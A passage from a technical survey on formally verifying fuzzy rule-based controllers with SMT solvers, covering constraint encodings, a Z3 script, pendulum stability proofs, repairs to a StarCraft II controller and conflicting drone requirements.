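Splitting up the problem can reduce accuracy, as with the turbofan tree. Henry and Cohen (2025), in *Comparative of Genetic Fuzzy regression techniques for aeroacoustic phenomenons*, used a genetic fuzzy tree with three membership functions per input to predict noise levels, and its output followed only the general trend.

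Gradient-based training has also improved. *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (Shankar, Louw and Cohen, 2025) describes fuzzy controllers trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. All four training runs reached the maximum CartPole score of 500. The abstract reports no variation after 20,000 updates, but the discussion mentions fluctuations at around 50,000.

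These controllers are not small rule bases in the sense needed for verification. The four inputs pass through a network with layers of 128 and 127 ReLU units, and the 16 Gaussian membership functions receive only its output. That network alone has about 17,000 parameters, more than an ACAS Xu network. A verifier would have to analyze the whole network, and the rules' conditions would refer to quantities with no obvious meaning to a reader. By comparison, VIPER produced a three-node tree that got a perfect score on a similar pole-balancing task.

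Some directly trained policies are also random. In *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026), the rules set only the probability of each action. Every action has some chance of occurring, so a property such as "never accelerate here" cannot hold. The engineer has to either prove a limit on the probability of accelerating or make the policy always choose the most likely action.

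The evidence from small tasks favours distillation, but it doesn't show that direct training must fail. Gevaert and colleagues trained their direct controllers with Q-learning, which Shankar and colleagues consider unstable for fuzzy policies. A good test would be to train rules on the raw inputs with PPO and compare them with distilled rules of the same size.

### Rule count and ease of verification

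Having fewer rules does not always make verification easier. In the Lunar Lander study, every rule has its own triangle for each input, with two feet and a peak where the formula can change. Four rules have up to 12 such points per input, which cut its range into 13 parts. A full grid with shared triangles has many more rules but far fewer pieces:

| Rule base with eight inputs | Rules | Boxes with one formula each, at most |
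|---|---|---|
| One rule per cluster | 4 | 816 million |
| One rule per cluster | 16 | 33 trillion |
| Full grid with three terms per input | 6,561 | 256 |

A solver would not go through the boxes one by one, and in many of them no rule fires. However, the corner check requires constant consequents, so it can work for the grid but not for the clustered rules, whose consequents are linear. A computer could verify an output limit for all 6,561 grid rules almost instantly, even though a person could not easily read them.

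Distillation also removes the shortage of data that makes large grids impractical for the turbofan model, because the original policy can label any number of states. The designer could reduce the grid further by treating the two leg contacts as on/off switches. Four tables over the other six inputs, one for each combination of contacts, would then be enough, with 2,916 rules in total. Neither Lunar Lander study tested how well such a grid would copy the original policy.

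Gaps between rules cause a different problem. The triangles in the Lunar Lander study end 1.5 standard deviations from the cluster's centre, and a rule stops firing if even one input is outside its triangle. If the eight inputs were independent and normally distributed, a rule would fire for only about 32% of the states in its own cluster. Neighbouring rules may cover some of the remaining states, but where no rule fires, the output is undefined, as in the first car example. The Gaussian rules have no such gaps but lost just as much fidelity, so gaps are unlikely to be the main reason for the poor result with 16 rules. Verification still requires a defined output in the gaps, which a full grid or a default rule would provide.

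The pruning method of Gevaert and colleagues can simplify verification by removing inputs, which shrinks the problem, and by merging membership functions, which leaves fewer curves to encode. Its importance weights, however, act as exponents and can make verification harder. Raising a Gaussian to the power 0.07 only makes it wider, but raising a triangle to that power turns its straight sides into fractional-power curves, which are much harder for a solver to handle. A designer who wants triangles should therefore either keep a condition at full weight or delete it.

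Designers should finish simplifying the rule base before verification, since merging and pruning change the policy. Any limit on the final action should also be in place by then. If a rule can propose a side thrust of −1.74 but the lander accepts nothing below −1, the formula must include the cut-off at −1, or the proof will be about a different controller.

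## Writing a rule base as solver constraints

To check a rule base with an SMT solver, an engineer writes the input ranges, the membership functions, the output formula and the negated property as constraints. The shape of the membership functions and the operator used for "and" determine the kind of arithmetic in these constraints. The arithmetic determines which solvers can handle them and what an answer proves.

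Of the tools in the table, Redlog simplifies polynomial formulas, and dReal handles exponentials and other smooth functions up to a small tolerance.

| Design choice | Arithmetic | Suitable solver | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, minimum, constant consequents | piecewise linear, if the output limit is a constant | Z3 or a verifier for ReLU networks | exact |
| Triangles, product, constant consequents | in each cell, a polynomial without squares | corner check for boxes, otherwise Z3 or Redlog | exact if the solver finishes |
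| Triangles, product, linear consequents or chained rule bases | polynomials with higher powers | Z3 or Redlog | exact, but the solver is less likely to finish |
| Gaussians | exponentials | dReal | proofs are exact, counterexamples hold up to a tolerance |
| Mamdani rules, minimum, centroid over fixed points | piecewise linear, if the output limit is a constant | Z3 or a verifier for ReLU networks | exact for those points |
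| Highest-scoring action | comparisons between scores | same as for the scores | same as for the scores, if the formula treats ties correctly |

### Minimum gives piecewise linear constraints

The weighted average contains a division, but a property with a fixed limit L can do without it. Let each rule have firing strength wᵣ and consequent cᵣ. As long as at least one rule fires, the sum of the firing strengths is positive, so multiplying both sides by it gives

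(w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) > L exactly when w₁(c₁ − L) + … + wₙ(cₙ − L) > 0.

Each cᵣ − L is a known number. If the membership functions are triangular and "and" is computed as the minimum, every wᵣ is piecewise linear, and so is the sum.

Suppose the cart controller used the minimum, and the designer wants to prove that the output is at most −0.2 whenever e is at least 0.5 and v is at least 0. A violation would have to satisfy

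0.2 min(1 − e, 1 − v) − 0.4 min(1 − e, v) − 0.6 min(e, 1 − v) − 0.8 min(e, v) > 0.

The lines v = e and e + v = 1 divide the box into three parts. In the part where v ≤ e and e + v ≤ 1, the four minimums are 1 − e, v, e and v, and the condition becomes 0.2 − 0.8e − 1.2v > 0. Since e is at least 0.5, the left side is at most −0.2, so there is no solution. The other two parts have no solution either, so the property holds for the minimum as well as for the product.

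This is the same kind of case split as for a ReLU network. Since min(a, b) equals a − max(0, a − b), and ReLU units can also compute triangular membership functions, the left side of the condition is a small ReLU network. The specialised network verifiers can also check such a rule base. *Alloy Goes Fuzzy*, by Silva, Cunha and colleagues, also supports the Łukasiewicz operator, max(0, a + b − 1), which is piecewise linear too.

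Multiplying out the denominator does not give linear constraints if the limit depends on an input. For the property "the output is at most −e", it multiplies the input e by the firing strengths. The constraints are also nonlinear if the rules have linear formulas as consequents.

### Product gives polynomial constraints

With the product, the firing strengths contain products of inputs, so the constraints are polynomials. Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every formula built from real numbers, addition, multiplication and comparisons. A solver can return irrational solutions exactly. According to *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020), Z3 stores an irrational solution as a polynomial together with an interval that contains only one of its roots. For example, the square root of 2 is the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2.

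A decidable problem can still be slow to solve. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, the classic general method, takes doubly exponential time, which can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for n variables. *On Sound Compilation of Reals* (2013) reports that Z3 could prove bounds for small polynomial functions, but took too long or returned "unknown" for more complex ones.

Ren, Kumar and Clark (2021) had similar trouble with a fuzzy model in *ReLIC*. The model had four inputs and computed its output with one of 54 polynomials, depending on where the inputs lay. They checked two properties, one of which required the output to stay between −1 and 1. The model checker JKind could not settle that property because none of its SMT solvers, including Z3, finished. Ren and colleagues then connected JKind to Redlog, which uses quantifier elimination. This method rewrites a statement such as "there is an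 x with y ≥ x²" as the equivalent "y ≥ 0". If the statement asks only whether any violating input exists, the rewriting leaves just "true" or "false". JKind with Redlog proved one property and found a counterexample to the other in less than 16 seconds.

The printed polynomial contains no squares, so it has the form the corner argument requires. If each of the 54 cases covers a box of inputs, 54 × 16 = 864 evaluations would have verified the output limit without a solver. Designers should therefore try the corner check first and save the solver for properties with slanted borders, where they need it.

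Silva and colleagues compared operators on four SMT solvers, with a limit of ten minutes per check. Checks with the product timed out most often. In one check, they asked for a situation in which a rule base for restaurant tips gives a generous tip. At least one solver answered within three seconds for the minimum and within half a second for the Łukasiewicz operator. For the product, two solvers returned "unknown" and two timed out. Run time also depended on the solver. In another check with the product, MathSAT timed out, but a different solver answered in under a quarter of a second.

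Verifying a controller that uses the product operator with the minimum instead may change the answer, so these timings do not justify the substitution. In a medical example, a patient whose strongest symptoms include chest pain always gets a diagnosis of chest problems under the minimum, but not under the other two operators.

Another approach is to use optimisation software. *Solving Fuzzy Satisfiability via Mixed-Integer Non-Linear Programming* (2026) applies it to fuzzy logic formulas, whose truth values lie between 0 and 1.

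### Gaussians bring in the exponential function

Tarski's algorithm does not cover exponentials, so whether Gaussian rules can always be verified exactly is an open question, as it is for the sigmoid networks Isac and colleagues studied. Two Gaussian rules can compute a sigmoid, and rules with linear formulas as consequents can compute the weighted sums between layers, so a chain of Gaussian rule bases can reproduce any sigmoid network. An exact method for verifying all such chains would therefore also verify all sigmoid networks.

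Solvers such as dReal avoid the problem by allowing a small error δ. They return one of two answers:

- "Unsat" means that the constraints have no solution, so the property holds exactly.
- "δ-sat" means that the constraints have a solution after each inequality has been loosened by δ. The property may be false, or it may be true with very little margin.

The output of the three Gaussian rules in the earlier example peaks at about 0.8518 between two centres, so the claim that it never exceeds 0.852 is true. With δ = 0.001, however, the solver may return "δ-sat", because some inputs give an output above 0.851. With δ = 0.0001 it must return "unsat", because no input gives an output above 0.8519. An engineer who gets "δ-sat" can run the controller on the returned input to check whether the violation is real, and reduce δ if it is not. The tolerance applies to the inequality as written, so multiplying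 out a denominator changes how much slack it allows in the output.

Some Gaussian rule bases need no exponentials at all. In this example the centres are evenly spaced and the widths are equal. If u stands for exp(8x − 4), the three firing strengths are in the ratio 1 : 7.39u : u², where 7.39 is rounded up slightly. An output above 0.86 would require

−0.86 + 1.035u − 0.36u² > 0.

The left side never rises above −0.11, so the output stays below 0.86 for every x. Training usually gives the rules different widths and uneven spacing, and then this substitution no longer works.

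Engineers can also replace a smooth function with simpler ones. Arnett and colleagues replaced the sine in their pendulum's equation of motion, which Z3 does not support, with the first three terms of its series, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. This polynomial is off by at most 9.72 × 10⁻¹¹ over the pendulum's range of angles. They considered this error acceptable and left it out of the constraints. Adding an unknown error term of up to 10⁻¹⁰ in either direction to the polynomial would make the proof cover the true sine. The same method works for a Gaussian if the engineer can bound the approximation error.

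Some controllers do not compute an exponential at run time. *Hardware-Enabled Fuzzy Inference* (2026) notes that Gaussians need either exponential functions or large lookup tables, both of which use a lot of hardware resources. If the controller uses a table, the engineer should encode the table, which removes the exponential and matches the device more closely.

### Centroids, chains and chosen actions

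The same multiplication works for the centroid of a Mamdani rule base when the controller computes it from fixed output points. If the combined curve has height hⱼ at the point yⱼ, the centroid is above L exactly when the sum of all (yⱼ − L)hⱼ is positive. In the burner example, the heights at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 watts were 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1. For a limit of 75 watts, the sum is −15 − 10 − 7.5 + 0 + 25 = −7.5, so the heating power is below the limit. When the inputs are unknown, each height is a maximum of minimums of the firing strengths and fixed numbers, so it is piecewise linear if the firing strengths are.

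An exact centroid over the continuous curve is harder to encode because even the area left after cutting off a triangle of base b at height w, b(w − w²/2), contains a squared term. The formula should match the controller's calculation, including the spacing of the sample points, since *Hardware-Enabled Fuzzy Inference* reports that the step size significantly affects accuracy.

Silva and colleagues wrote a program that translates fuzzy controllers from MATLAB files into constraints. For Mamdani rules, the program does not support centroid defuzzification and instead picks the output term with the highest degree. A proof about their automatic heater therefore does not apply to a heater that uses the centroid.

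For chained rule bases, the engineer gives each output its own variable and uses it as an input to the next rule base. This keeps the formulas short and preserves the links between shared inputs. The earlier chain that multiplies e by 1 − e becomes a = e, b = 1 − e and y = ab, so the solver no longer treats a and b as independent. The turbofan tree of Henry and colleagues also needs a maximum, which Z3 can express with a condition, because each component's damage is the larger of its efficiency and flow scores. If an intermediate output is a weighted average with a changing denominator D, the constraint is y × D = N, where N is the numerator. This introduces a product even when the rules use the minimum.

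To prove that a controller never chooses "push right", the engineer asks the solver for an input where that action's score is at least as high as every other score. This also settles the cases that a corner check can leave open. If all actions share the same firing strengths, the denominators cancel and the formula only has to compare numerators. Asking for "at least as high" is safer than asking for "strictly higher", which could miss a tie that the running code resolves in favour of "push right". However, the solver may then report a tie that the code would resolve in favour of another action.

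### The cart controller as a script

The following script uses Z3's Python interface to check the original property of the cart controller, with the product for "and":

```python
from z3 import *

e, v = Reals("e v")

def neg(x):  return If(x < 0, -x, 0)
def zero(x): return If(x < 0, 1 + x, 1 - x)
def pos(x):  return If(x > 0, x, 0)

terms = [neg, zero, pos]
table = [[1.0,  0.8,  0.0],
         [0.6,  0.0, -0.6],
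         [0.0, -0.8, -1.0]]

push = Sum([table[i][j] * terms[i](e) * terms[j](v)
            for i in range(3) for j in range(3)])

s = Solver()
s.add(e >= -1, e <= 1, v >= -1, v <= 1)
s.add(e >= 0.5, v >= 0)
print(s.check())

s.add(push > -0.2)
print(s.check())
```

The first line loads Z3, and the second declares e and v as unknown real numbers. The three functions are the triangles for N, Z and P. `If` takes a condition, the value if it is true, and the value if it is false. The lists `terms` and `table` hold the terms and the nine consequents in the same order as the original rule table.

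The next line multiplies each consequent by its two degrees and adds up the results. It needs no division because the nine firing strengths always add up to 1. At this point the script builds a formula for the push in terms of e and v rather than calculating a number.

`Solver()` creates an empty list of constraints. The first `add` sets the input ranges, and the second sets the precondition, which is the part of the property after "whenever". The first check tests whether any input meets these conditions and should return `sat`, meaning that one exists. The property requires a push of at most −0.2, so the script then adds the negated limit, a push greater than −0.2. The second check should return `unsat`, which proves the property. A result of `unknown` would leave the property unproved.

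Changing the −0.8 in the last row to 0.2 should turn the second answer into `sat`. The command `print(s.model())` then displays the counterexample. Z3 may return any violating input, not necessarily the worst one at e = 1 and v = 0.

### Translation errors

A solver checks the formulas it receives, which may describe a different controller from the intended one. Some mistakes produce a strange counterexample, but others produce a false proof:

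| Mistake | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No rule fires for some inputs | an impossible output, or no sign at all | ask for an input where the firing strengths add up to zero |
| A border belongs to no cell | an impossible output exactly at a peak, or no sign at all | ask for an input in the range but outside every cell |
| Two cells overlap and their formulas disagree | the solver finds no violation there, because no output satisfies both | ask for a shared input where the formulas differ |
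| No input meets the precondition | `unsat` for every property, even an absurd one | leave out the negated limit and expect `sat` |
| Wrong consequent, sign or operator | a plausible answer about another controller | compare the formula with the running code on many inputs, including the peaks |

The two car rules show how a solver can miss a gap. If the formula contains the division, Z3 may assign any value to zero divided by zero, so it could report a braking level of 5 as a counterexample, which an engineer would notice. If the engineer multiplies out the denominator, the same input gives 0 > 0, which is false, so the solver cannot report the gap. A separate query for a zero denominator would return either the known gap, at 0 m and 0 m/s, or a second one that is easier to overlook, at 100 m and 20 m/s. The engineer then has to add a rule or encode the controller's default output. The heater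 of Silva and colleagues defaults to half power, following MATLAB's convention.

Borders between cells cause trouble mainly when the engineer writes a separate formula for each cell. Arnett and colleagues assigned each border to the cell above it and included both borders in the uppermost cells, so every input belonged to exactly one cell. The script avoids this problem by defining the triangles instead of the cells, but its input ranges are essential because the formula for "zero" becomes negative outside them.

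A wrong unit can make a precondition empty. If the car's closing speed lies between 0 and 20 m/s and someone enters a minimum of 50, thinking in kilometres per hour, no input satisfies the precondition. The solver will then "prove" both that the car brakes hard and that it does not brake at all.

Rounded constants can also change the solver's answer. Ren and colleagues print a polynomial with the coefficient 59.25926, which is probably 1600/27 rounded to five decimals. If the exact output only just meets a limit, the rounded formula may violate it, and Z3 would detect the violation because it reads decimals as exact fractions.

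An engineer can test the whole translation at once by planting a bad rule, as Arnett and colleagues did with their pendulum. If the solver still finds no violation, the formula or the property is wrong, or the planted rule does not affect the inputs being checked. Planting a fault in each rule in turn makes the test more informative. In the cart example, only four rules fire where e is at least 0.5 and v is at least 0. Setting any one of their consequents to +1 should produce `sat`, while changing any of the other five should leave the answer at `unsat`. A different pattern would suggest swapped rows, a reversed sign or a wrong range.

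### Starting from code or from definitions

Symbolic execution requires less translation because it starts from the controller's program. It runs the program with symbols in place of input values, follows both sides of every branch and collects the conditions along each path. An SMT solver then checks each path for a violation. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) apply this to fuzzy models in *Symbolic Verification of Fuzzy Logic Models*. Their symbolic execution uses models they wrote of the common fuzzy functions and inference rules, so a mistake in one of those models could still affect the result. They describe their work as ongoing and their evaluation as preliminary.

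A proof assistant checks mathematical definitions and proofs that a person writes, often with some automation. Researchers have used PVS (Prototype Verification System) to define a fuzzy rule-based classifier and prove basic properties of its procedure. This takes more human effort than running Z3 on one table of rules, but a theorem can cover every rule base of a given kind. The corner argument would be a good candidate because an engineer could reuse its machine-checked proof for each new controller instead of encoding the whole rule base again.

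## Checking single decisions and repairing violations

Two studies ran such checks on fuzzy controllers tuned by genetic algorithms. One controller balances a pendulum, and the other commands units in the video game StarCraft II. Because the algorithms set many of the details, the designers could not be sure how the controllers would behave for every input, and the solvers found violations in both.

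### A pendulum controller

Arnett and colleagues verified a controller that balances a 1 m, 1 kg rod upright by applying a torque at its pivot. The controller's inputs are the angle error and that error's rate of change. Each input has seven terms, from "negative big" to "positive big", which gives 49 rules and 36 cells. The researchers gave Z3 one formula per cell, each with a single product term like the one in the cart controller. For comparison, they checked a linear controller whose torque is 113 times the error plus 7.6 times its rate of change.

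They first required the torque to push the rod back toward the target angle. If the error and its rate are both positive or both negative, the torque must have the same sign. The error is the target angle minus the actual angle, so a positive torque reduces a positive error. Z3 found no violation in any cell for either controller.

Arnett and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy controller always produces negative feedback, but the proof does not show this for every case. The requirement does not cover cases where the error and its rate have opposite signs. In those cases, the rod is already moving back toward upright, and the right torque depends on its speed and distance from upright. If the "zero" terms peak at zero, these cases make up 18 of the 36 cells.

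The published rule table is enough to confirm the result without a solver. These are the torques for inputs that are zero or positive:

| | Rate is zero | Rate is small | Rate is medium | Rate is big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error is zero** | zero | small | medium | medium |
| **Error is small** | small | medium | medium | big |
| **Error is medium** | medium | medium | big | big |
| **Error is big** | medium | big | big | big |

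All nonzero entries are positive. The output in each cell lies between the consequents at its corners, so the torque cannot be negative here. The rules for negative inputs mirror these.

To test their setup, the researchers planted a bad rule. When the error and its rate were both "negative big", the changed rule applied a big positive torque, which pushed the rod further away. Z3 identified the cell with the violation. This fault was easy to catch because it was as large as possible and lay in a cell that the requirement covered. Eighteen of the 49 rules combine a positive input with a negative one, and none of them affects the covered cells, so the check would find no violation even if someone reversed all 18.

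### A Lyapunov condition

The researchers also tried to prove that the controller is stable, meaning that a rod that starts close to upright stays close to upright. They used a Lyapunov function, V, which works like a measure of energy. V is zero when the rod is upright and still, and positive otherwise. If V never increases, the rod cannot drift far from where it started. If V also falls to zero, the rod returns to upright.

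How fast V changes depends only on the rod's current angle θ, its speed ω and the torque T, so a solver can search for a single state in which V increases without simulating a run. If no such state exists, the proof covers runs of any length that stay within the range.

The difficulty is choosing V. In an early draft of the study, Arnett and colleagues tried

V = ½ω² + ½(θ + ω)² + 2(1 − cos θ)

and required it to decrease everywhere. They calculated its rate of change at many points in MATLAB and found no violation, but Z3 found violations in two cells. This left the question of stability undecided. The violations show that this V does not always decrease, but a different V might.

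One of the violations may be trivial. When the rod is upright and still, V stays at zero under any working controller, so it doesn't decrease there. The formula in the draft does not exclude that state.

In the later, fuller version, Arnett and colleagues required only that V never increase, which removes this problem. They also changed V to ½ω² + 243(1 − cos θ). They checked angles within about 7 degrees of upright and speeds up to 1.63 radians per second. Their grid of test points again contained no violations, but Z3 found violations in eight cells. They simulated 625 starting states in each of those cells, 5,000 runs in total, and judged that the controller was probably stable.

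The new V could not have worked for this controller, whatever number replaced 243. The rate of change of V is 3ω(T + 85.9 sin θ). For V not to increase, T must be at most −85.9 sin θ when the rod is moving slowly in the positive direction, and at least that value when it is moving slowly in the negative direction. At zero speed, T therefore has to equal −85.9 sin θ. But the fuzzy controller's torque at zero speed consists of straight segments, which cannot follow a sine curve. Each of the six angle intervals must contain a violation, so at least six cells had to fail. For the same reason, no choice of coefficients for the two terms would work, although the researchers suggest searching for better ones.

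The linear controller shows why a failed V leaves stability undecided. Arnett and colleagues tested it with 334 in place of 243, and Z3 found a violation there too. One example is an angle of 0.1 and a speed of 0.01, where V rises at a rate of about 0.007. The violations form thin wedges next to zero speed and fill only about 0.8% of the range, so a grid of test points can easily miss them. However, the function

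V = ½ω² + 169.5θ² − 14.715(1 − cos θ)

changes at a rate of −22.8ω², which is never positive. The linear controller is therefore stable in this model, even though the violation of the other function was real.

The same idea works for the fuzzy controller. The term 169.5θ² is the energy that a spring would store if it pushed back as hard as the linear controller does at zero speed. Replacing it with the corresponding energy for the fuzzy torque makes V change at a rate of 3ω times the difference between the current torque and the torque at zero speed. This rate is never positive if the torque never falls as the error rate rises. Checking this monotonicity property takes 42 comparisons between neighbouring rules, and the published table passes all of them. The fuzzy controller is therefore also stable if its torque on a tilted, stationary rod exceeds the torque from gravity. The simulations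 suggest that it does, but proving it requires the numerical consequents, and the table gives only their names.

### The StarCraft II controller

In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips trained a controller for one difficult battle. Six marines, a medivac that heals them and a siege tank face 16 zerglings, fast creatures that attack at close range. When the game's built-in controls run both sides, the marines' side loses with at least seven zerglings still alive on average.

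The controller consists of six rule bases with two inputs each and 150 rules in total. A genetic algorithm evolved 60 candidates over 50 generations and tested each candidate in three battles per generation, 9,000 in total. Each candidate's score was its worst result of the three, so one lucky run could not make a poor candidate look good. The score rewarded surviving marines and remaining health and penalised surviving enemies and wasted time. The winning candidate kept four of its six marines alive in its lowest-scoring battle.

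The score did not include any of the four requirements that the researchers later checked. They wrote each requirement in words such as "very high" and then replaced the words with numbers from the membership functions. All the inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1:

| Requirement | Conditions | Limit | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healing | the marine's health is above 0.75 and it is taking no damage | healing bid below 0.25 | violated, bid of 0.30 |
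| Shared target | the target's health is below 0.15 and another marine is already attacking it | firing bid below 0.25 | proved |
| Limited friendly fire | the shot would also hit friendly units, the weakest of them has health between 0.15 and 0.40, and the shot's effectiveness is below 0.75 | tank's firing bid below 0.50 | violated, bid of 0.55 |
| No friendly fire | the shot would also hit a friendly unit | tank's firing bid below 0.50 | violated, bid of 0.55 |

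A bid is a score for a possible target. The medivac and the marines choose the target with the highest bid, while the tank fires only if its highest bid is above 0.50. The two tank requirements therefore forbid shots outright. The healing requirement is weaker, because the medivac would still choose a healthy marine with a bid of 0.20 if every wounded marine had a lower bid. Requiring wounded marines to have higher bids than healthy ones would express the intention better.

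The model checker JKind checked that each requirement always holds. Since the rule bases have no memory of earlier decisions, this is the same as checking every possible input.

For the healing requirement, JKind returned a counterexample in which a marine has full health and no damage. Only one rule fires for this input: if health is very high and the damage rate is none, then the healing bid is low. Ernest and colleagues fixed the violation by changing "low" to "very low". In a small test battle, the original medivac healed the less wounded of two marines first, and the other died. After the change, both survived.

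The counterexample for limited friendly fire was harder to trace. The weakest friendly unit in range had a health of 0.25, and the rule bases for effectiveness and safety both returned 0.5. A third rule base combined these values into a bid of 0.55. Changing any of the three rule bases could have lowered the bid. The researchers chose to reduce the outputs of the safety rule base because they wanted the labels in the tree to keep their meaning. They adjusted these outputs until JKind found no violation.

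This requirement doesn't protect marines with health below 0.15. In a test battle, the repaired tank killed a marine that was close to death, which didn't violate the requirement.

The shared-target requirement is stricter than it sounds, because the printed formula applies whenever the input for marines already attacking is above 0. In an example of an explained decision elsewhere in the paper, a controller gives a "very high" bid to a target with a health of 0.04 when that input is 0.01, which would violate the requirement. The example therefore cannot describe the verified controller, unless JKind checked something other than the printed formula.

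### Obeying the rule and losing the mission

The researchers also repaired the tank by hand until JKind proved that it met the no-friendly-fire requirement. They then tested it with two marines against six zerglings. The results of the three test runs were:

| Controller | What the tank did | Marines lost | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | killed both marines while shooting at zerglings | 2 of 2 | won |
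| Repaired for limited friendly fire | killed a dying marine, then held its fire near the other | 1 of 2 | won |
| Repaired for no friendly fire | held its fire when zerglings surrounded the marines | 2 of 2 | lost |

In the last run, the tank did not fire at a group of zerglings around a marine. The zerglings killed both marines and then reached the tank, which cannot hit targets next to it. The controller did what the proof guaranteed, but the requirement only restricted the tank's shots and did not cover the marines' survival. Ernest and colleagues compare such a requirement to a speed limit, which makes a journey slower but may still be necessary. The comparison is reasonable if friendly fire is unacceptable in itself, but the requirement was the wrong one if the aim is to keep the marines alive. The three runs also involve some chance, so they cannot show how often each controller would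 win.

The printed formula may be even stricter than the researchers intended. It requires the tank's bid to stay below 0.50 for any friendly splash damage above 0. In most fuzzy controllers the output changes gradually, so the bid could not be above 0.50 at zero splash damage either, and the tank would never fire. Yet in the test run it took a safe first shot. Either its bid jumps at zero or the check differed from the formula, and the researchers do not explain which. Applying the limit only above a small threshold, such as 0.05, would let the bid fall gradually.

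Another limit is that the proofs cover only the bids, not how the game responds to them. The paper doesn't give a score for the repaired controllers in the original battle against 16 zerglings, so how the repairs affected performance there is unknown. All three researchers disclose that they worked for Thales Avionics, which sells the fuzzy logic and training software they used. The trained controller and the software are not public, and the paper does not print the full rule tables. Other researchers can repeat the general approach but not check these proofs, whereas anyone can inspect the pendulum's rule table.

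### From counterexample to repair

The repairs in StarCraft suggest a general procedure:

1. Fix the numbers in every requirement before changing the controller. If "very high" means the peak of a membership function, moving that peak would otherwise change the requirement as well.
2. Run the controller's own code on the counterexample. If it gives a different output from the solver's, correct the formula first.
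3. Decide whether the input can occur and whether the output is really unacceptable. If not, the requirement needs changing.
4. List the rules that fire for that input, with their firing strengths.
5. Change the consequent of a rule that contributes strongly to the violation. Moving a membership function is riskier, because it affects every rule that uses the term.
6. Check the requirement again for its whole range of inputs.
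7. Check all the other requirements again, and repeat the simulations that measure performance.

The faulty cart controller shows why the sixth step matters. Its counterexample was (1, 0), where only the faulty rule fires, so a designer might change that rule's consequent from +0.2 to −0.2, which is just enough to satisfy the limit there. But at (0.5, 0) the rule has the same weight as the rule for "e is Z and v is Z", whose consequent is 0, so the output is only −0.1. A second check would find this violation or a similar one. Lowering the consequent to −0.4, the value calculated earlier, removes all the violations.

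For complete tables with constant consequents, a linear program can find such a repair directly. If the membership functions stay fixed, the output at each corner is a weighted sum of the consequents, with known weights, so every limit at a corner is a linear inequality in the consequents. The program can find the smallest change to the consequents that satisfies all the limits, or show that no such change exists.

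The smallest change isn't always sensible. In the cart example, the designer could also set the faulty consequent to −0.2 and lower the consequent for "e is Z and v is Z" from 0 to −0.2. The total change is 0.6, the same as for the repair above, but the controller then pushes a cart that is already standing at its target. The requirements for a repair should therefore include the good behaviour it must preserve, which here is a push of zero at the target.

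Repairing a rule base is easier than repairing a typical neural network because each rule affects only a small part of the input space. In the pendulum controller, a rule affects at most four of the 36 cells, and a rule in a corner of the table affects only one. Changing a weight in a neural network can alter the output over a much larger area. In the StarCraft controller, a change to the healing rules cannot affect the firing requirements, because they involve separate rule bases. The two tank requirements share rules. Since the no-friendly-fire requirement has the same limit and fewer conditions, proving it also proves the limited-friendly-fire requirement.

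Sometimes requirements conflict, and then no repair can satisfy them all. Arnett, Ernest and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation*, checked a controller that steers a drone along a virtual corridor. Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), an article that the researchers approved, lists the four requirements:

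- At its lowest or highest speed, the drone must not receive commands beyond its capabilities.
- It must not attempt a turn without enough room ahead.
- If a side sensor measures less than 50 m to the wall, the drone must turn away from that wall.
- In the middle of a straight corridor, it must continue to fly straight and level.

In a corridor less than 100 m wide, the drone can be less than 50 m from both walls. It would then have to turn left and right at the same time, and also fly straight if it were in the middle. A designer can find such conflicts before training by using a solver to check that every allowed input has at least one output that satisfies all the requirements. Research Outreach reports that the trained controller violated several requirements, and that the team left these violations for future work. The article does not attribute the violations to conflicting requirements.

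### Checking during training

A finished controller is hard to repair by hand when it has many rules chosen by an algorithm. Retraining it takes time and may produce new violations. Thales' patent *Optimization with behavioral evaluation and rule base coverage* therefore moves the formal checks into training, where a genetic algorithm verifies each candidate controller and lowers its score for every violation.

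The size of the penalty depends on the requirement. In an example about an autonomous vehicle, failing to avoid trees and walls halves a candidate's score or reduces it to zero, while missing a fuel efficiency target lowers the score by only 1 to 5%. The algorithm can keep a candidate that performs well but breaks some requirements, because the candidate's descendants might combine its performance with another candidate's compliance. If the penalties are mild, however, the final controller may violate a requirement, so it needs a full check before use.

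The patent also proposes counting how often each rule fires during training. If a rule never fires, changing its consequent does not affect the score, so training cannot favor a good value over a dangerous one. These rules are good places to look for violations. The StarCraft controller was trained on only one battle, so some of its rules may have fired very rarely, although the paper does not report the counts.

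Checking every candidate in the StarCraft study against all four requirements would have taken 12,000 checks, or 3 hours and 20 minutes at one second each. Complete tables with few inputs would need far less time, because the corner check takes a fraction of a second. A slow solver could make the method impractical for larger trees, but the algorithm could run simulations first and verify only the best candidates.

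Training under the no-friendly-fire requirement might also have produced a better strategy. The manual repair changed only the tank and left the marines with tactics that had evolved alongside a tank that fired near them. A genetic algorithm could have adjusted both, for example by moving the marines away from the zerglings so the tank had a clear shot.

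## Checking behaviour over time

Safe individual decisions do not guarantee a safe run, so proving a whole run safe means including the environment in the check. The environment can be harder to handle than the rules.

### Correct decisions in an unsafe run

*A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance* (Cook, Arnett and Cohen, 2017) describes a controller that keeps small drones apart. It sorts each encounter between two drones into one of a few cases and chooses to go in front, go behind, turn left or turn right. For "go in front" and "go behind", three fuzzy rules set the turn rate. The researchers used JKind and Z3 to prove that the controller always selects the correct action and that the rules always turn the drone in the correct direction. But in simulations with a mixed fleet, the controller prevented 99.98% of mid-air collisions. This rose to 100% when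 a central system also separated the drones earlier.

The published formula shows how a turn in the right direction can be too weak. Let h be the relative heading divided by 360°, r the distance divided by 185 m, and c the closing speed divided by its maximum of 61.8 m/s. For h below 0.5, the turn rate for "go in front" is

(1 + (1 − 4h)(1 − r)c) / 2.

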